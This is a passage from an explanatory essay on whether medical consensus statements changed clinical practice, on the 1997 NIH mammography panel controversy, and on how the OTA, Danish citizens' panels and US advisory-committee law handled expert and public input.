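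On these figures, the national trend could account for most or all of the ten-point rise in western Washington, even allowing for the flat years after the trial and the fall after Nancy Reagan's operation. A quarter of a point a month adds up to about three points a year, and the midpoints of the two periods that Lazovich and colleagues compared are more than four years apart. The narrowing gaps are better evidence that the conference changed practice, since an official statement might well persuade surgeons who had not been following the research. But late adopters tend to catch up with early ones even without such a statement.

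Surgeons in other countries adopted breast-conserving surgery without waiting for an American panel. De Koning, van Dongen and van der Maas (1994), in *Changes in use of breast-conserving therapy in years 1978-2000*, found that its use in the Netherlands rose modestly after the first publication on a trial in 1981 and sharply between 1985 and 1990, after a second publication. By 1990, 36 per cent of Dutch women with newly diagnosed invasive breast cancer had breast-conserving surgery. In south-east England, the mastectomy rate among women under 50 fell from 52 per cent in 1984 to 28 per cent in 1988, according to *Variations in the management and survival of women under 50 years*.

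Neither country is a perfect control for the United States, because insurers, hospitals and patients differ. But both cases strongly suggest that American surgeons would have changed their practice even without the conference. Most plausibly, the trial was the main reason they changed, and the panel persuaded some of them a little sooner. Du and colleagues suggest that the statement may also have helped sustain the increase. That is possible, since use had levelled off once before, but the unchanged rate of increase does not directly support it.

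The 1990 recommendation also makes RAND's earlier finding harder to interpret. RAND had judged surgeons by whether they removed the whole breast, as an earlier NIH panel advised. A surgeon who was already removing only the tumour would presumably have failed that test, even though a later NIH panel preferred the smaller operation. Doctors who don't comply may therefore include some who are ahead of the experts as well as some who are behind.

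### A guideline that asked surgeons to do less

After breast-conserving surgery, a pathologist inks the surface of the removed tissue and checks whether cancer reaches the edge. Surgeons long disagreed about how wide a margin of healthy tissue was enough, and many operated again when the margin seemed too narrow. In 2014 American societies of cancer surgeons and radiation oncologists issued a consensus guideline stating that a margin was adequate if no ink touched the tumour.

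*Changes in reoperation after publication of consensus guidelines on margins*, by Marinovich, Noguchi and colleagues, combined 30 studies with 599,016 participants. Twenty-one of the studies compared actual reoperations before and after the guideline. The odds of a second operation fell by 24 per cent in studies of whole populations and by 38 per cent in studies of individual hospitals. If 20 in every 100 women had needed another operation before the guideline, about 16 would have needed one afterwards by the population figure and about 13 by the hospital figure. The population figure is the better guide to national practice, because hospitals that publish their own results may be the ones that adopted the guideline most readily.

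These are before-and-after comparisons, so they can't rule out other causes of the change. The case for a real effect is still stronger than for most NIH statements. The guideline gave surgeons a single rule to apply to every pathology report, and following it spared patients a second operation. Across six cost studies, the median saving was $3,540 for each woman who avoided one. The guideline also made it easier for surgeons to defend leaving a narrow margin alone, because they could cite the position of two professional societies.

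Even so, surgeons did not always follow the guideline. *Factors Associated with Reoperation in Breast-Conserving Surgery for Cancer* covers operations that 71 members of the American Society of Breast Surgeons recorded in 2017. Of the patients with invasive cancer who had more tissue removed, at least 24 per cent had it removed because of margins that the guideline treated as adequate. These surgeons had volunteered their data to a quality registry, so others may have followed it less closely.

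Bundred and colleagues have since challenged the guideline's scientific basis with a meta-analysis, described in *Re-Excision After Positive Margins in Breast-Conserving Surgery*, that had enough data to compare "no ink on tumour" with a margin of at least one millimetre. They recommended that international guidelines adopt the one-millimetre minimum. If the societies accept this, some patients who now avoid a second operation will need one, and a consensus that doctors readily adopted will have lasted little more than a decade.

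### Thirty years of advice on birth after a caesarean

Most evaluations followed doctors for a year or two, but the history of vaginal birth after caesarean in the United States covers the three decades between two NIH consensus conferences. For most of the twentieth century, doctors believed that a woman who had given birth by caesarean needed a caesarean for every later birth. Studies in the 1960s cast doubt on this, and in 1980 an NIH panel questioned routine repeat caesareans and described when a woman might attempt labour.

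Between 1980 and 1996, more doctors offered vaginal birth to women who had had a caesarean, and more women chose it. *Increasing Patient Access to VBAC* (Leeman and King, 2011) reports that 28.3 per cent of these women had a vaginal birth by 1996. The slow rise suggests that RAND may have looked too early to see the whole effect of the 1980 statement. But it does not show that the statement caused the rise, because professional guidelines also came to encourage vaginal birth during this period.

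The trend then reversed, and by 2006 the rate of vaginal birth after caesarean had dropped to 8.5 per cent, lower than the 1980 statement would have led readers to expect. In New Jersey, where officials tracked births electronically, women with an earlier caesarean had another in less than half of births in 1997 and in nearly 85 per cent in 2008.

NIH appointed another panel in 2010 to examine what had happened. The panel's report, *NIH Consensus Development Conference Statement on Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* (Cunningham, Bangdiwala and colleagues, 2010), again concluded that attempting labour was a reasonable option for many women with one earlier caesarean. About 74 per cent of those who tried had a vaginal birth. This proportion had stayed constant while the number trying fell sharply, because fewer women had the chance to try or chose to.

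Part of the explanation was medical. The scar on the uterus tears in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts at labour, but a tear can kill or injure the baby. The panel put deaths around the time of birth at 130 per 100,000 when women attempted labour and 50 per 100,000 when they had a planned caesarean. It called the difference small, and the risk of attempting labour comparable to that for women in labour with a first child. But an obstetrician who had seen a tear might reasonably judge the risk differently, and there were no randomised trials to settle the question.

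In 1999 a change in professional rules made it much harder for hospitals to let women attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists stopped advising doctors to encourage these attempts and told them to offer them instead. It also required that doctors able to perform an emergency caesarean be "immediately available". Many small hospitals could not keep a surgeon and an anaesthetist on hand at all hours. In two surveys of administrators, 30 per cent of hospitals had stopped allowing attempts because they could not meet the requirement, and more than half of those that still allowed them had needed to change their policies.

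In a 2009 survey by the college, 30 per cent of obstetricians said they had stopped offering attempts at labour or performing these births because of the risk or fear of lawsuits. The panel thought that liability had contributed to the 1999 rule. The decline also began to sustain itself. Younger doctors were less willing to offer attempts, perhaps because they had trained when few women were making them.

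The rule cannot have started the decline, which began three years earlier, and the panel found no data showing how much each cause contributed. *Vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2011) also attributes a major effect to nonmedical factors. The expert consensus lasted, in that two NIH panels 30 years apart broadly agreed, but practice moved towards it for 16 years and then away from it, once following it became legally and practically risky.

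The 1999 rule also rested on consensus and expert opinion, which the college classed as Level C evidence. It still changed hospital policy within a few years, which the NIH conferences seldom did. A hospital that ignored the college's staffing rule would have had trouble defending itself in court after a death, whereas ignoring an NIH statement carried little risk.

### What went with change

Almost all of this evidence is observational, so it cannot show what would have happened if someone had backed a failed statement more actively. Lomas's group tested this directly in a randomised trial, published in 1991, that compared two ways of getting doctors to follow a guideline encouraging attempts at labour after a caesarean. The trial involved 76 physicians in 16 community hospitals and 3,552 cases.

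In one group, the researchers audited doctors' records and told the doctors how well they were complying with the guideline. In another, a local opinion leader, a doctor whom colleagues trusted and listened to, taught them about it. After two years, doctors in the audit group did no better than a control group. Among doctors taught by an opinion leader, the rate of attempted labour was 46 per cent higher and the rate of vaginal birth 85 per cent higher. Only this group reduced its overall caesarean rate, and the researchers found no harm to patients.

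Both groups had the same guideline, so its wording cannot explain the difference between them. Doctors responded to a colleague who knew their hospital and could answer objections. The trial was small, however, and later ones found weaker effects. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 24 randomised trials. In the 18 with comparable data, opinion leaders, often combined with other measures, raised compliance by a median of 10.8 percentage points. It remained uncertain whether patients fared better.

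Lomas thinks that consensus statements fail because their sponsors assume that informing doctors is enough to change what they do. Doctors also respond to colleagues, hospital rules, how they are paid and what patients ask for, and he argues that sponsors need to use all of these influences together. Few organisations were doing so in 1991, when his team interviewed 38 Canadian bodies with a stake in childbirth, including ministries, hospital associations, medical societies and community groups. About three-quarters of their current and planned activities were newsletters, conferences and the like. When asked what they would do with unlimited money, none proposed new hospital rules based on the research, and even the government bodies did not suggest financial incentives.

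The cases in which practice changed fit Lomas's argument fairly well. In Norway the government endorsed the recommendations, ignoring the American staffing rule carried a risk of lawsuits, and the margin guideline let surgeons safely do less work. A large trial had supported breast-conserving surgery before the panel met. The Ontario statement was widely publicised and most obstetricians agreed with it, but neither their pay nor their hospitals' rules changed to support it.

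This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and the conditions overlap too much to rank. For instance, strong evidence makes it easier for a government to endorse a statement and for a respected colleague to defend it. The cases do show that publicity and agreement are not enough, since the Ontario obstetricians had both and went on operating much as before.

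## Why were medical consensus panels disputed?

Doctors who disagreed with a consensus statement could usually ignore it, but an NIH panel on breast cancer screening met open opposition in January 1997. Cancer specialists attacked the panel's draft as soon as they heard it, and the head of the institute that had requested the conference criticised the draft the same day. The US Senate took up the matter within two weeks. The panel's members had split by the time it published its final statement.

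### The mammography conference of 1997

Screening mammography means X-raying the breasts of women without symptoms to find cancer early. Trials had shown it cut deaths from breast cancer by about a third among women aged 50 to 69. The evidence for women in their forties was weaker. Fewer of them get the disease, and mammograms miss up to a quarter of their invasive cancers, compared with a tenth in older women.

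In 1988 the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of NIH, began advising women in their forties to have a mammogram every one or two years. It withdrew this advice in 1993. When Swedish researchers reported new results in 1996, the NCI's director, Richard Klausner, asked for a consensus conference. He let the NIH office that ran such conferences choose the panel, to avoid any appearance of bias.

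The final statement, NIH's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Ages 40–49* (1997), lists the panel's five questions: whether screening reduced deaths, what risks it carried, what other benefits it had, how benefits and risks differed for women at higher risk of the disease, and what research should come next. The list did not include whether doctors should recommend screening.

Panel members received nearly 150 research papers and met in December to outline the issues. At the conference they heard 32 experts in a day and a half, before an audience of 1,100, and then drafted in private as usual. The Cancer Letter's *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* (1997), a trade newsletter report, says they finished at 3.15 a.m. At nine o'clock the chairman, the epidemiologist Leon Gordis, read the draft aloud. The panel found that the data did not justify recommending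 mammograms to all women in their forties. It said that each woman should decide for herself, and that insurers should pay if she chose to have one.

The oncology news site CancerNetwork reported that the panel was unanimous, and NIH later confirmed that all the members had agreed at first, but they had agreed on less than it seemed. Within days, Daniel Sullivan, a radiologist, and Jeanne Petrek, a breast surgeon, said they would advise women in their forties to have annual mammograms. Another member, the oncologist Leslie Laufman, said she would tell her own daughter to start at 50. All three could accept the draft because it left the choice to the woman without recommending either option.

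The audience questioned the panel for an hour and a half. Daniel Kopans, a Harvard radiologist, said that releasing the statement uncorrected would be fraudulent. When a panellist said the panel admired the Swedish trials, the Swedish radiologist Laszlo Tabar replied that he saw no sign of this in the statement.

Klausner was in the audience at the press conference that followed, and when a reporter asked for his opinion, Gordis invited him to speak. He said that the evidence for screening was stronger than the panel had said. The New York Times quoted him as "shocked" by the conclusions, but he told The Cancer Letter that he had been shocked by the anger in the room. Testifying to senators two weeks later, Klausner (1997), in *Mammography Screening for Women Ages 40-49*, said that he agreed with the panel's conclusion but objected to the balance and tone of the draft, which he thought played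 down the benefits and exaggerated the risks.

### How the consensus broke

On 4 February the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution on mammograms for women in their forties. According to The Cancer Letter's *Senate To NCI* (1997), the non-binding resolution urged the NCI's advisory board to consider recommending them, or else to refer the public to other organisations' guidelines. The US Senate's *Mammography* (1998), the published record of four hearings, confirms the vote. The chairman, Arlen Specter, opened the first hearing the next day by saying that he already had a "fixed opinion" in favour of screening.

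Petrek had resigned from the panel on 3 February. In her letter, which the Senate printed, she accepted that the trials did not justify starting mammograms at 40 for every American woman. She left because she found the draft one-sided and because her suggestions had hardly changed it.

Petrek's resignation explains why some sources give the panel 13 members and others 12. Thirteen people agreed to the draft in January, and 12 remained when NIH published the final version. Two of the 12, Sullivan and the obstetrician Ruthann Zern, signed a minority report recommending routine screening for women in their forties. It was only the third minority statement in 103 conferences. NIH's foreword explains Sullivan and Zern's dissent but does not mention Petrek, so readers would not have known that three of the original 13 members had rejected the majority's text.

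The National Cancer Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, then took up the question. It failed to agree at its meeting on 25 February and left a subcommittee to draft a statement, which the board approved by postal ballot, 17 votes to 1. The board recommended a mammogram every one to two years for women in their forties at average risk. The NCI accepted this recommendation on 27 March, two months after the panel had declined to recommend screening for all women in that age group.

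The Cancer Letter's *NCI Faced Pressure From Congress, HHS, White House, On Mammography Statement* (1997) reports that, in the interim, thirty-nine women in Congress wrote to urge a quick decision. Unnamed sources said Specter had threatened to call for Klausner's resignation, but Specter denied this. White House and health department officials wanted the board to recommend annual mammograms, as the American Cancer Society had just done.

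Board members said the pressure had not affected their decision, and they did not recommend annual screening. This is weak evidence of independence, because Klausner had kept the officials' demands from them until it was too late to change the text. The NCI had also treated the board differently in 1993, when the director at the time overruled its 14 to 1 vote to keep the old advice.

### What the critics objected to

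Many critics thought the panel had misread the evidence. Trials in Gothenburg and Malmö had found 44 and 36 per cent fewer breast cancer deaths among women offered screening in their forties, but the panel wrote in its draft only that "some studies" showed a decrease. Barbara Rimer, who chaired the advisory board, complained that the panel had given no confidence intervals and had not refuted the new findings. She also doubted that anyone could digest so much new data and write a report overnight.

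Donald Berry, a statistician on the panel, replied that the members had ignored nothing and that the new data barely changed the combined result of the trials. The critics' own figures were uncertain. One speaker's analysis of the five Swedish trials put the reduction at 23 per cent, but its confidence interval ran from a 41 per cent reduction to a 1 per cent increase. Klausner's estimate, from eight trials including Canadian data, was about 15 per cent.

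Still, the draft had given readers too little information to judge its conclusions. The final statement reported a 16 per cent reduction in breast cancer deaths after about ten years, with a confidence interval of 2 to 28 per cent. The panel's majority still doubted that screening women in their forties caused the reduction, because many women in the trials kept having mammograms after 50. Stephen Feig, a radiologist who had spoken at the conference, told the Senate that at least three quarters of the benefit came from cancers found before 50.

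By March the people on opposite sides were using almost the same number.

| Who | Estimated reduction in breast cancer deaths | Advice for women in their forties |
|---|---|---|
| Panel majority | 16% | Each woman should decide |
| Panel minority | 17% | Encourage routine screening |
| Klausner, in February | About 15% | Each woman should decide |
| Advisory board | About 17% | Screening every one to two years |
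| Ingvar Andersson, leader of the Malmö trial | 36% in his own trial | A matter of personal preference |

Andersson calculated that 625 women would need repeated screening to extend one life, and he thought the balance of cost and benefit unfavourable. Klausner's figures imply about 1,300 women for each death avoided, and the panel estimated 2,500. Andersson had the most favourable estimate but was among those least inclined to recommend screening, which is hard to explain if the dispute was only about the data.

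Even people who accepted the conclusion, including Klausner and Petrek, complained about the tone. The draft gave more space to risks than to benefits, and some of the risks were speculative. David Hoel, the panellist who testified to the Senate, explained that the answer on risks was longer because it had more subtopics, but this does not account for its wording. The panel had cited an estimate that radiation from yearly mammograms might cause one death per 10,000 women, and in the final version it added that nobody had demonstrated any cancer from such doses. Sullivan and Zern thought the wording was still slanted. For instance, the majority wrote that the benefits "may include earlier detection", when the data left no doubt that mammograms found cancers earlier.

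Other critics said NIH had chosen the wrong people. Feig accused the NCI staff who helped plan the conference of arranging it to repeat the institute's 1993 conclusion. Kopans asked panellists to raise their hands if the NCI funded them, but Gordis consulted NIH staff and answered that there was no conflict of interest. NIH had barred from the panel anyone who had written on the subject or had a financial stake in the result. Klausner said nobody at the NCI had picked the members, and Hoel said the members had no contact with the institute.

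At least one panellist, Laufman, did run a programme with NCI support. It is unclear which way that support might have biased a panellist, since the panel's conclusion matched the NCI's existing policy but the NCI's director was more supportive of screening. The radiologists had interests too. Kay Dickersin, the epidemiologist who cast the only vote against the board's recommendation, pointed out in Epi Monitor's *National Cancer Institute Ignores Advice of Consensus Panel on Mammograms* that mammograms could be very profitable for radiologists and hospitals.

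The remaining objection was that the panel had decided a question of values. Specter asked why the burden of proof should fall on those who favoured screening, and whether anyone had shown that women in their forties would not benefit. The panel answered that advice to an entire healthy population needs stronger evidence than a doctor's advice to one patient. Sullivan and Zern rejected this distinction and said they would give the same advice to a relative, a patient and women of that age in general.

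The panel also said it had left the decision about values to each woman. Susan Chu, another member, told Congress that scientists should not create certainty to reassure the public, according to Epi Monitor's *Review of Epidemiologic Data on Breast Cancer Screening Evokes Strong Reactions*. The American Cancer Society thought the panel had left women to carry the burden alone. Dickersin thought it paternalistic to assume that women needed a simple instruction, but she also saw a practical reason for wanting one, because insurers might refuse to pay without an official recommendation, even though the panel had said they should pay.

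This objection is the hardest to answer. A panel can correct a missing confidence interval, but trials cannot show how many false alarms are worth one extended life. Declining to recommend screening until the evidence is stronger is a judgement about which mistake is worse. The advisory board made the opposite judgement while admitting that the benefit might "increase, decrease or disappear", in a statement quoted in The Cancer Letter's *As Zeneca Buys Salick, Implications For Oncology Managed Care Uncertain* (1997). Frederick Li, who helped lead the board's subcommittee, said he found other people's views easier to understand once he saw the task as one of public policy.

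### Choosing people who already agree

NIH kept committed advocates off its panels, and critics then complained that the members did not appreciate the evidence. Panels that admit advocates face the opposite complaint, that they are stacked with people who favour one position. *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* (Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues, 2024) examined a statement published in *Nature* on ending COVID-19 as a public health threat. The statement came from a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals in several rounds and usually see the group's ratings between rounds.

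Four chairs chose a core group of 40 people, 29 of whom they knew well, and the core group proposed further experts. The full panel had 386 members and produced 41 statements and 57 recommendations. Kepp and colleagues checked the names of the 367 members who agreed to be named against the public membership lists and open letters of groups that wanted to eliminate the virus.

At least 14 of the 40 core members (35 per cent) and 73 of the 367 named panellists (20 per cent) had taken part in such campaigns. Only two of the 73 disclosed this, although *Nature* required authors to declare unpaid membership of advocacy organisations. The panel did not carry out a systematic review of the evidence, and its text did not contain the words "lockdown", "learning loss" or "cost-benefit".

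The failure to disclose is well documented, but its effect on the conclusions is less certain. Kepp and colleagues used membership of a campaign as a proxy for bias and had no comparison panel to show what other experts would have written. Four fifths of the named panellists did not appear on the lists, though many similar groups publish no lists. The critics had allegiances too. One of them declares in *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity* that he signed the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 statement against general lockdowns.

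Financial interests can also influence a panel before anyone votes. Merck KGaA, a German company that makes fertility drugs, had the idea for *Patients with low prognosis in ART*, a Delphi consensus on fertility treatment. It paid for the project and set the general topic, but it took no part in writing the statements and could not change them. The project's scientific board consisted of two coordinators and 12 other experts. Each board member suggested two or three more people, and these 41 people joined the 12 experts to form a panel of 53.

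Excluding everyone with financial ties may leave few specialists in some fields. One of Kepp's co-authors, an oncologist, declares consulting fees from 13 companies, all unrelated to the paper. Some guideline organisations exclude people with recent ties, and some ask members to avoid new ones for several years afterwards. These rules do not cover loyalty to a campaign or a theory, and researchers disagree about whether such loyalty should count as a conflict of interest.

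### Do the remedies work?

Disclosure of panelists' interests is the easiest remedy. It lets readers discount a statement, but it does not change who wrote it, and it depends on panelists being honest or outsiders being willing to search for undisclosed ties. Databases record drug companies' payments to doctors, but no comparable register exists for membership of advocacy groups. Kepp and colleagues argue that a heavily stacked panel is untrustworthy even if it discloses everything, and that journals should avoid publishing its statements.

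Anonymous voting protects members who might otherwise give in to a chair or a senior colleague. In the *Society of Surgical Oncology Consensus Statement* on genetic tests for melanoma, 20 panellists voted anonymously on each recommendation. Those with a conflict of interest involving an affected company were expected to abstain, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Every recommendation reached the required 80 per cent agreement among those who voted after one round. A secret ballot cannot show whether the panellists agreed because the evidence was clear or because they were like-minded.

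Panels are more informative when they publish the results of each round. In *Occupational human papillomavirus exposure risks for laryngeal surgeons and phoniatricians*, a Delphi study completed in January 2026, only one of 18 statements reached consensus in the first round, and more did so in the second. Readers can see that most of the agreement came later, but not whether panellists were persuaded by argument or conformed to the group. *Development of routine-data-compatible quality indicators for the management of osteoarthritis*, a 2025 Delphi study of arthritis care, acknowledges that showing panellists the group's ratings may have encouraged them to conform, and that the credibility of such findings depends largely on who is on the panel.

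Published dissent worked fairly well in 1997. The minority report let readers compare the two sides point by point and see that they disagreed on ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never spread. The majority counted finding it as a possible harm, because some women would have unnecessary treatment, while the minority counted it as a benefit. But the report appeared weeks after the press conference, long after the public argument had begun, and it could not include Petrek, who had left. The right to dissent also doesn't help when the organisers have invited nobody who disagrees.

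Kepp and colleagues put most weight on systematic reviews, in which researchers collect and grade all the relevant studies by a stated method. They cite research suggesting that consensus reached without a systematic review is three to five times as likely to produce misleading advice. A review makes it harder for a panel to pick only the studies that support its view, but it would not have settled the 1997 dispute, because both sides had already combined the trials and reached similar figures.

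Reviewers can also reopen a question. In 2001 a review by Ole Olsen and Peter Gøtzsche in *The Lancet* concluded that two of the early Swedish trials were poorly designed and that there was no evidence to support mammography. An expert panel working for the NCI then recommended that the institute include such criticisms on its website, according to the BMJ's *US panel finds insufficient evidence to support mammography*. Many British screening experts questioned the review. On 28 February 2002, less than five years after the NCI had adopted its new advice, two US Senate subcommittees held a joint hearing on the conflicting findings, published as *Making Sense of the Mammography Controversy* (2002).

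## What happened when technology assessment let outsiders in?

The mammography dispute was partly about a question of value that no trial could answer. Most new technologies raise similar questions, and governments have tried several ways of deciding who should answer them, partly through technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's effects to inform public decisions. The US Congress hired experts to set out the choices but made the decisions itself. Denmark put the questions to panels of ordinary citizens. A separate American law left experts in charge but gave the public a right to watch them.

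### Experts who made no recommendations

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its members early notice of the good and bad effects a technology might have. Until then, they had depended heavily on the executive agencies for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes a senator who complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its money.

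A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office could start a study only at the request of a committee chair or the board, or after its director consulted the board. *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) describes how OTA's staff did the work with advice from panels of technical experts and stakeholders (people with a direct interest in the outcome). Since the panels only advised, their members did not have to agree on a text.

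OTA's reports described policy options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted this with the National Academies, whose expert committees generally try to agree on what Congress should do. He thought many members of Congress would rather see the pros and cons of each option and make up their own minds.

This arrangement avoided the pressure to agree that NIH panels faced on their last night, but it did not prevent accusations of bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, charged that OTA staff had let politics distort a study of President Reagan's planned missile shield. Government experts questioned the study's technical accuracy. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director commended the study, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. A finding that a weapon is unlikely to work helps one side of a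 political dispute even if it comes without a recommendation.

Critics also complained that OTA's reports, which could take 18 months or more, often arrived after Congress had decided. In 1995 a new Republican majority cut the office's funding. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, acknowledged OTA's "invaluable service" but argued that other agencies did the same work. The office closed that September, after producing about 750 assessments and other papers.

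Richard Sclove, who ran the Loka Institute, a group promoting public participation in science, suggested another reason why OTA closed. It had never regularly involved lay people, so it may have lacked a constituency willing to defend it. One former staff member called the charge of excluding citizens "outrageous". The two sides partly meant different things by participation. OTA had consulted organised interest groups extensively, while Sclove wanted it to involve people who belonged to none.

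### How a Danish citizens' panel worked

The Danish parliament set up the Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, during public controversy over biotechnology and information technology. American scientists had discussed the risks of gene technology without the public at Asilomar a decade earlier, but the Danish board had a duty to stimulate public debate. It borrowed the NIH conference format, which Danish doctors were already using for medical questions, and replaced the expert panel with lay citizens. It held its first lay consensus conference in 1987.

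Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, describes a process that takes eight days, spread over about three months:

1. **Recruitment.** The organisers choose 10 to 25 citizens with no special knowledge of the subject and no strong ties to an interest group. They aim for a mixture of people, since so small a group cannot represent the population statistically.
2. **Preparatory weekends.** The citizens meet for two weekends to study the topic and get to know one another. They write the questions for the conference and choose speakers from a list of experts and interest groups.
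3. **Questioning.** For the first two days of the conference, the speakers answer these questions in front of an audience. Between sessions the citizens withdraw to discuss what they have heard and prepare further questions.
4. **Drafting.** The citizens write their report together over the last two days, with help from a facilitator who is not an expert on the subject.
5. **Delivery.** They present the report to decision-makers in public. At some conferences the speakers may reply, and the citizens may then revise their text.

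Hendriks describes recruitment by random selection, with quotas for characteristics such as sex, but Guston reports that European organisers had relied entirely on people who answered advertisements. Such volunteers probably have more time and more interest in public affairs than other people.

Like NIH panels, the Danish citizens drafted in private and had to produce an agreed text. They were meant to reach agreement through discussion and shared understanding, which *The Danish consensus conference* distinguishes from a majority vote or a negotiated bargain. Their main advantage over an NIH panel was that they controlled the agenda. A Danish panel could have added the question that NIH's planners left out of the mammography conference, although an advisory committee still prepared the panel's reading material and the list of possible speakers.

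### Did the Danish parliament listen?

Some decisions in parliament followed the citizens' reports. After the 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. It also passed legislation after a 1989 conference on the human genome. The citizens may not have caused either decision, because gene technology was already controversial in Denmark and politicians had other advisers, who sometimes recommended the same thing.

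The main evaluation is *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998). Joss surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some in depth and reported a poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. He concluded that public participation could assist parliament's own assessment of technology but not replace it. Guston cites the same research as evidence that the conferences influenced debate within parties and in parliament. That evidence is largely what politicians said about themselves, and the Ontario obstetricians showed how far such accounts can differ from what people do.

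Hendriks found that some Danish conferences led parliament to pass or amend laws, while others had little or no direct effect on policy. Members of parliament did not have to consider the citizens' advice, but the Board was in regular contact with them and their committees. She found little evidence that conferences outside Denmark had a substantial effect on policy. Museums, universities or campaign groups had organised many of these, and some took place after the government had already decided.

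Even in Denmark, politicians could debate a technology without addressing the public's concerns about it. Danish citizens held a consensus conference on genetically modified food in 1999. In *Listened to, but not heard!*, Lassen examined parliamentary debates on such food in 2002 and 2015 and described a failure to represent the public. He studied public concerns in general, so this is only indirect evidence about the conference.

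The Danish government dissolved the Board in 2011, after the Board had held more than 20 consensus conferences, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation. A successor foundation still uses the format, but it is private. The Board's closure makes Sclove's explanation of OTA's closure less convincing, because the Board had involved ordinary citizens for over two decades.

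### An American panel with nobody to advise

Sclove and others brought the Danish format to the United States in April 1997, with a panel near Boston on telecommunications and the future of democracy. Student volunteers telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen numbers and found 125 people who might take part. The organisers selected nine panellists from this group and recruited six more through posters and community groups to make the panel more diverse. The panellists received $100 a day, attended two preparatory weekends, heard 16 experts and wrote a four-page statement. The project cost about $64,000.

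Too few experts could stay for the whole event, so the organisers dropped the session at which a Danish panel would have questioned all of them together. In *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, Sclove regretted this because joint questioning lets citizens play experts off against one another.

Guston's graduate students interviewed 37 people seven to nine months later, including all but one of the panellists. Nobody could name a law, regulation, budget or other public decision that the panel had changed. The three congressional staff members they interviewed had all received the report, but none had passed it beyond their immediate office.

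The panel's lack of influence was not a complete failure, because the organisers had mainly wanted to find out whether the format would work in America. No public body had commissioned the panel or promised to respond to it. The panellists' control of the agenda also contributed to the lack of influence. The project staff had briefed them on upcoming decisions, but they chose to discuss broader subjects. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and regulators now needed detailed advice on how to apply it.

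The panel did educate its members. Nine of the 14 interviewed said they had learned some or a lot about telecommunications, and ten had since advised family, friends or neighbours on the issues. Only four felt more able to influence public policy. Five were dissatisfied with the report, and one complained, as NIH panellists had, of rushing at the end. All 14 would gladly have served again. Guston thought the format had proved workable, and warned that repeating it without trying to influence policy would now be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

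### A right to watch the experts

In 1972 Congress also passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which opened expert advice in another way. A committee that a federal agency sets up or uses for advice must have a balanced membership, announce its meetings, admit the public, keep detailed minutes and make its documents available. *The Federal Advisory Committee System* (2011) explains that committees can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as national security, but must still publish a summary in an annual report.

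For 25 years the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government, assumed that the Act did not cover its committees. Three animal-protection groups challenged this assumption after a committee revising a guide to the care of laboratory animals refused to let them attend its deliberations. Most of the committee's 16 members were scientists who used animals in their research. The committee had held public forums but met privately to discuss the text.

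The case depended on whether the government had "utilized" the committee in the sense the Act intended. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Shalala*, Judge Silberman (1997) ruled that it had, because the health department relied on the guide and the Academy was a "quasi-public" organisation that Congress had created to advise the government. By then the committee had held its last meeting, so the groups could not attend.

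Academy officials then asked Congress for an exemption. They told the General Accounting Office, whose *Federal Research* (1998) examined the dispute, that open deliberation would discourage frank criticism and make members harder to recruit. They also objected that a federal official would have to attend each meeting and could adjourn it, because that official might come from the agency paying for the study. Writing and approving a charter for each committee could take another 6 to 12 months.

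The evidence that open meetings would hurt recruitment was thin. The General Accounting Office questioned 12 current and former committee members. Only three said they would probably refuse to serve if deliberations were open, and six said it would depend on the topic. Still, 11 of the 12 wanted the Academy to be able to deliberate in private. The Academy had chosen whom to question, so these answers may overstate the opposition to open meetings.

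Congress granted the exemption in December 1997, but with conditions. Under the text reproduced in the National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1997), a federal agency may not use advice from an Academy committee if the agency controlled the committee. The Academy must also:

- publish the members' names and short biographies, and invite comments on them;
- try to balance the membership, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any it considers unavoidable;
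- generally open the meetings at which the committee gathers evidence from outsiders;
- publish a summary of each closed meeting, listing the members present and the topics;
- publish the final report and name the outside experts who reviewed the draft.

Outsiders know who attended a closed Academy meeting but not what the attendees argued, which is almost the reverse of the Chatham House Rule. The Academy also has a strong reason to comply with the conditions, because a report that breaches them is useless to the agency that commissioned it. The conditions were still in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Requirements Relating to National Academy of Sciences* (2026).

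In the first six months, Academy committees closed at least part of 300 of their 353 meetings. The committees spent 45 per cent of their meeting time in private, where the General Accounting Office could count the hours. The public made little use of its new right to comment on appointments, submitting only 13 comments about the membership of a committee. Three criticised particular people, one of whom the Academy later dropped from consideration, though not necessarily because of the comment.

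Committees without an exemption must still meet in public, but courts often find a breach only after the committee has given its advice. In 2025 the US energy secretary picked five scientists to write a report that questioned the severity of global warming. The group met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. A federal judge found in January 2026 that the department had broken the Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), but the group had already published its report in July 2025.

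### Uptake and legitimacy

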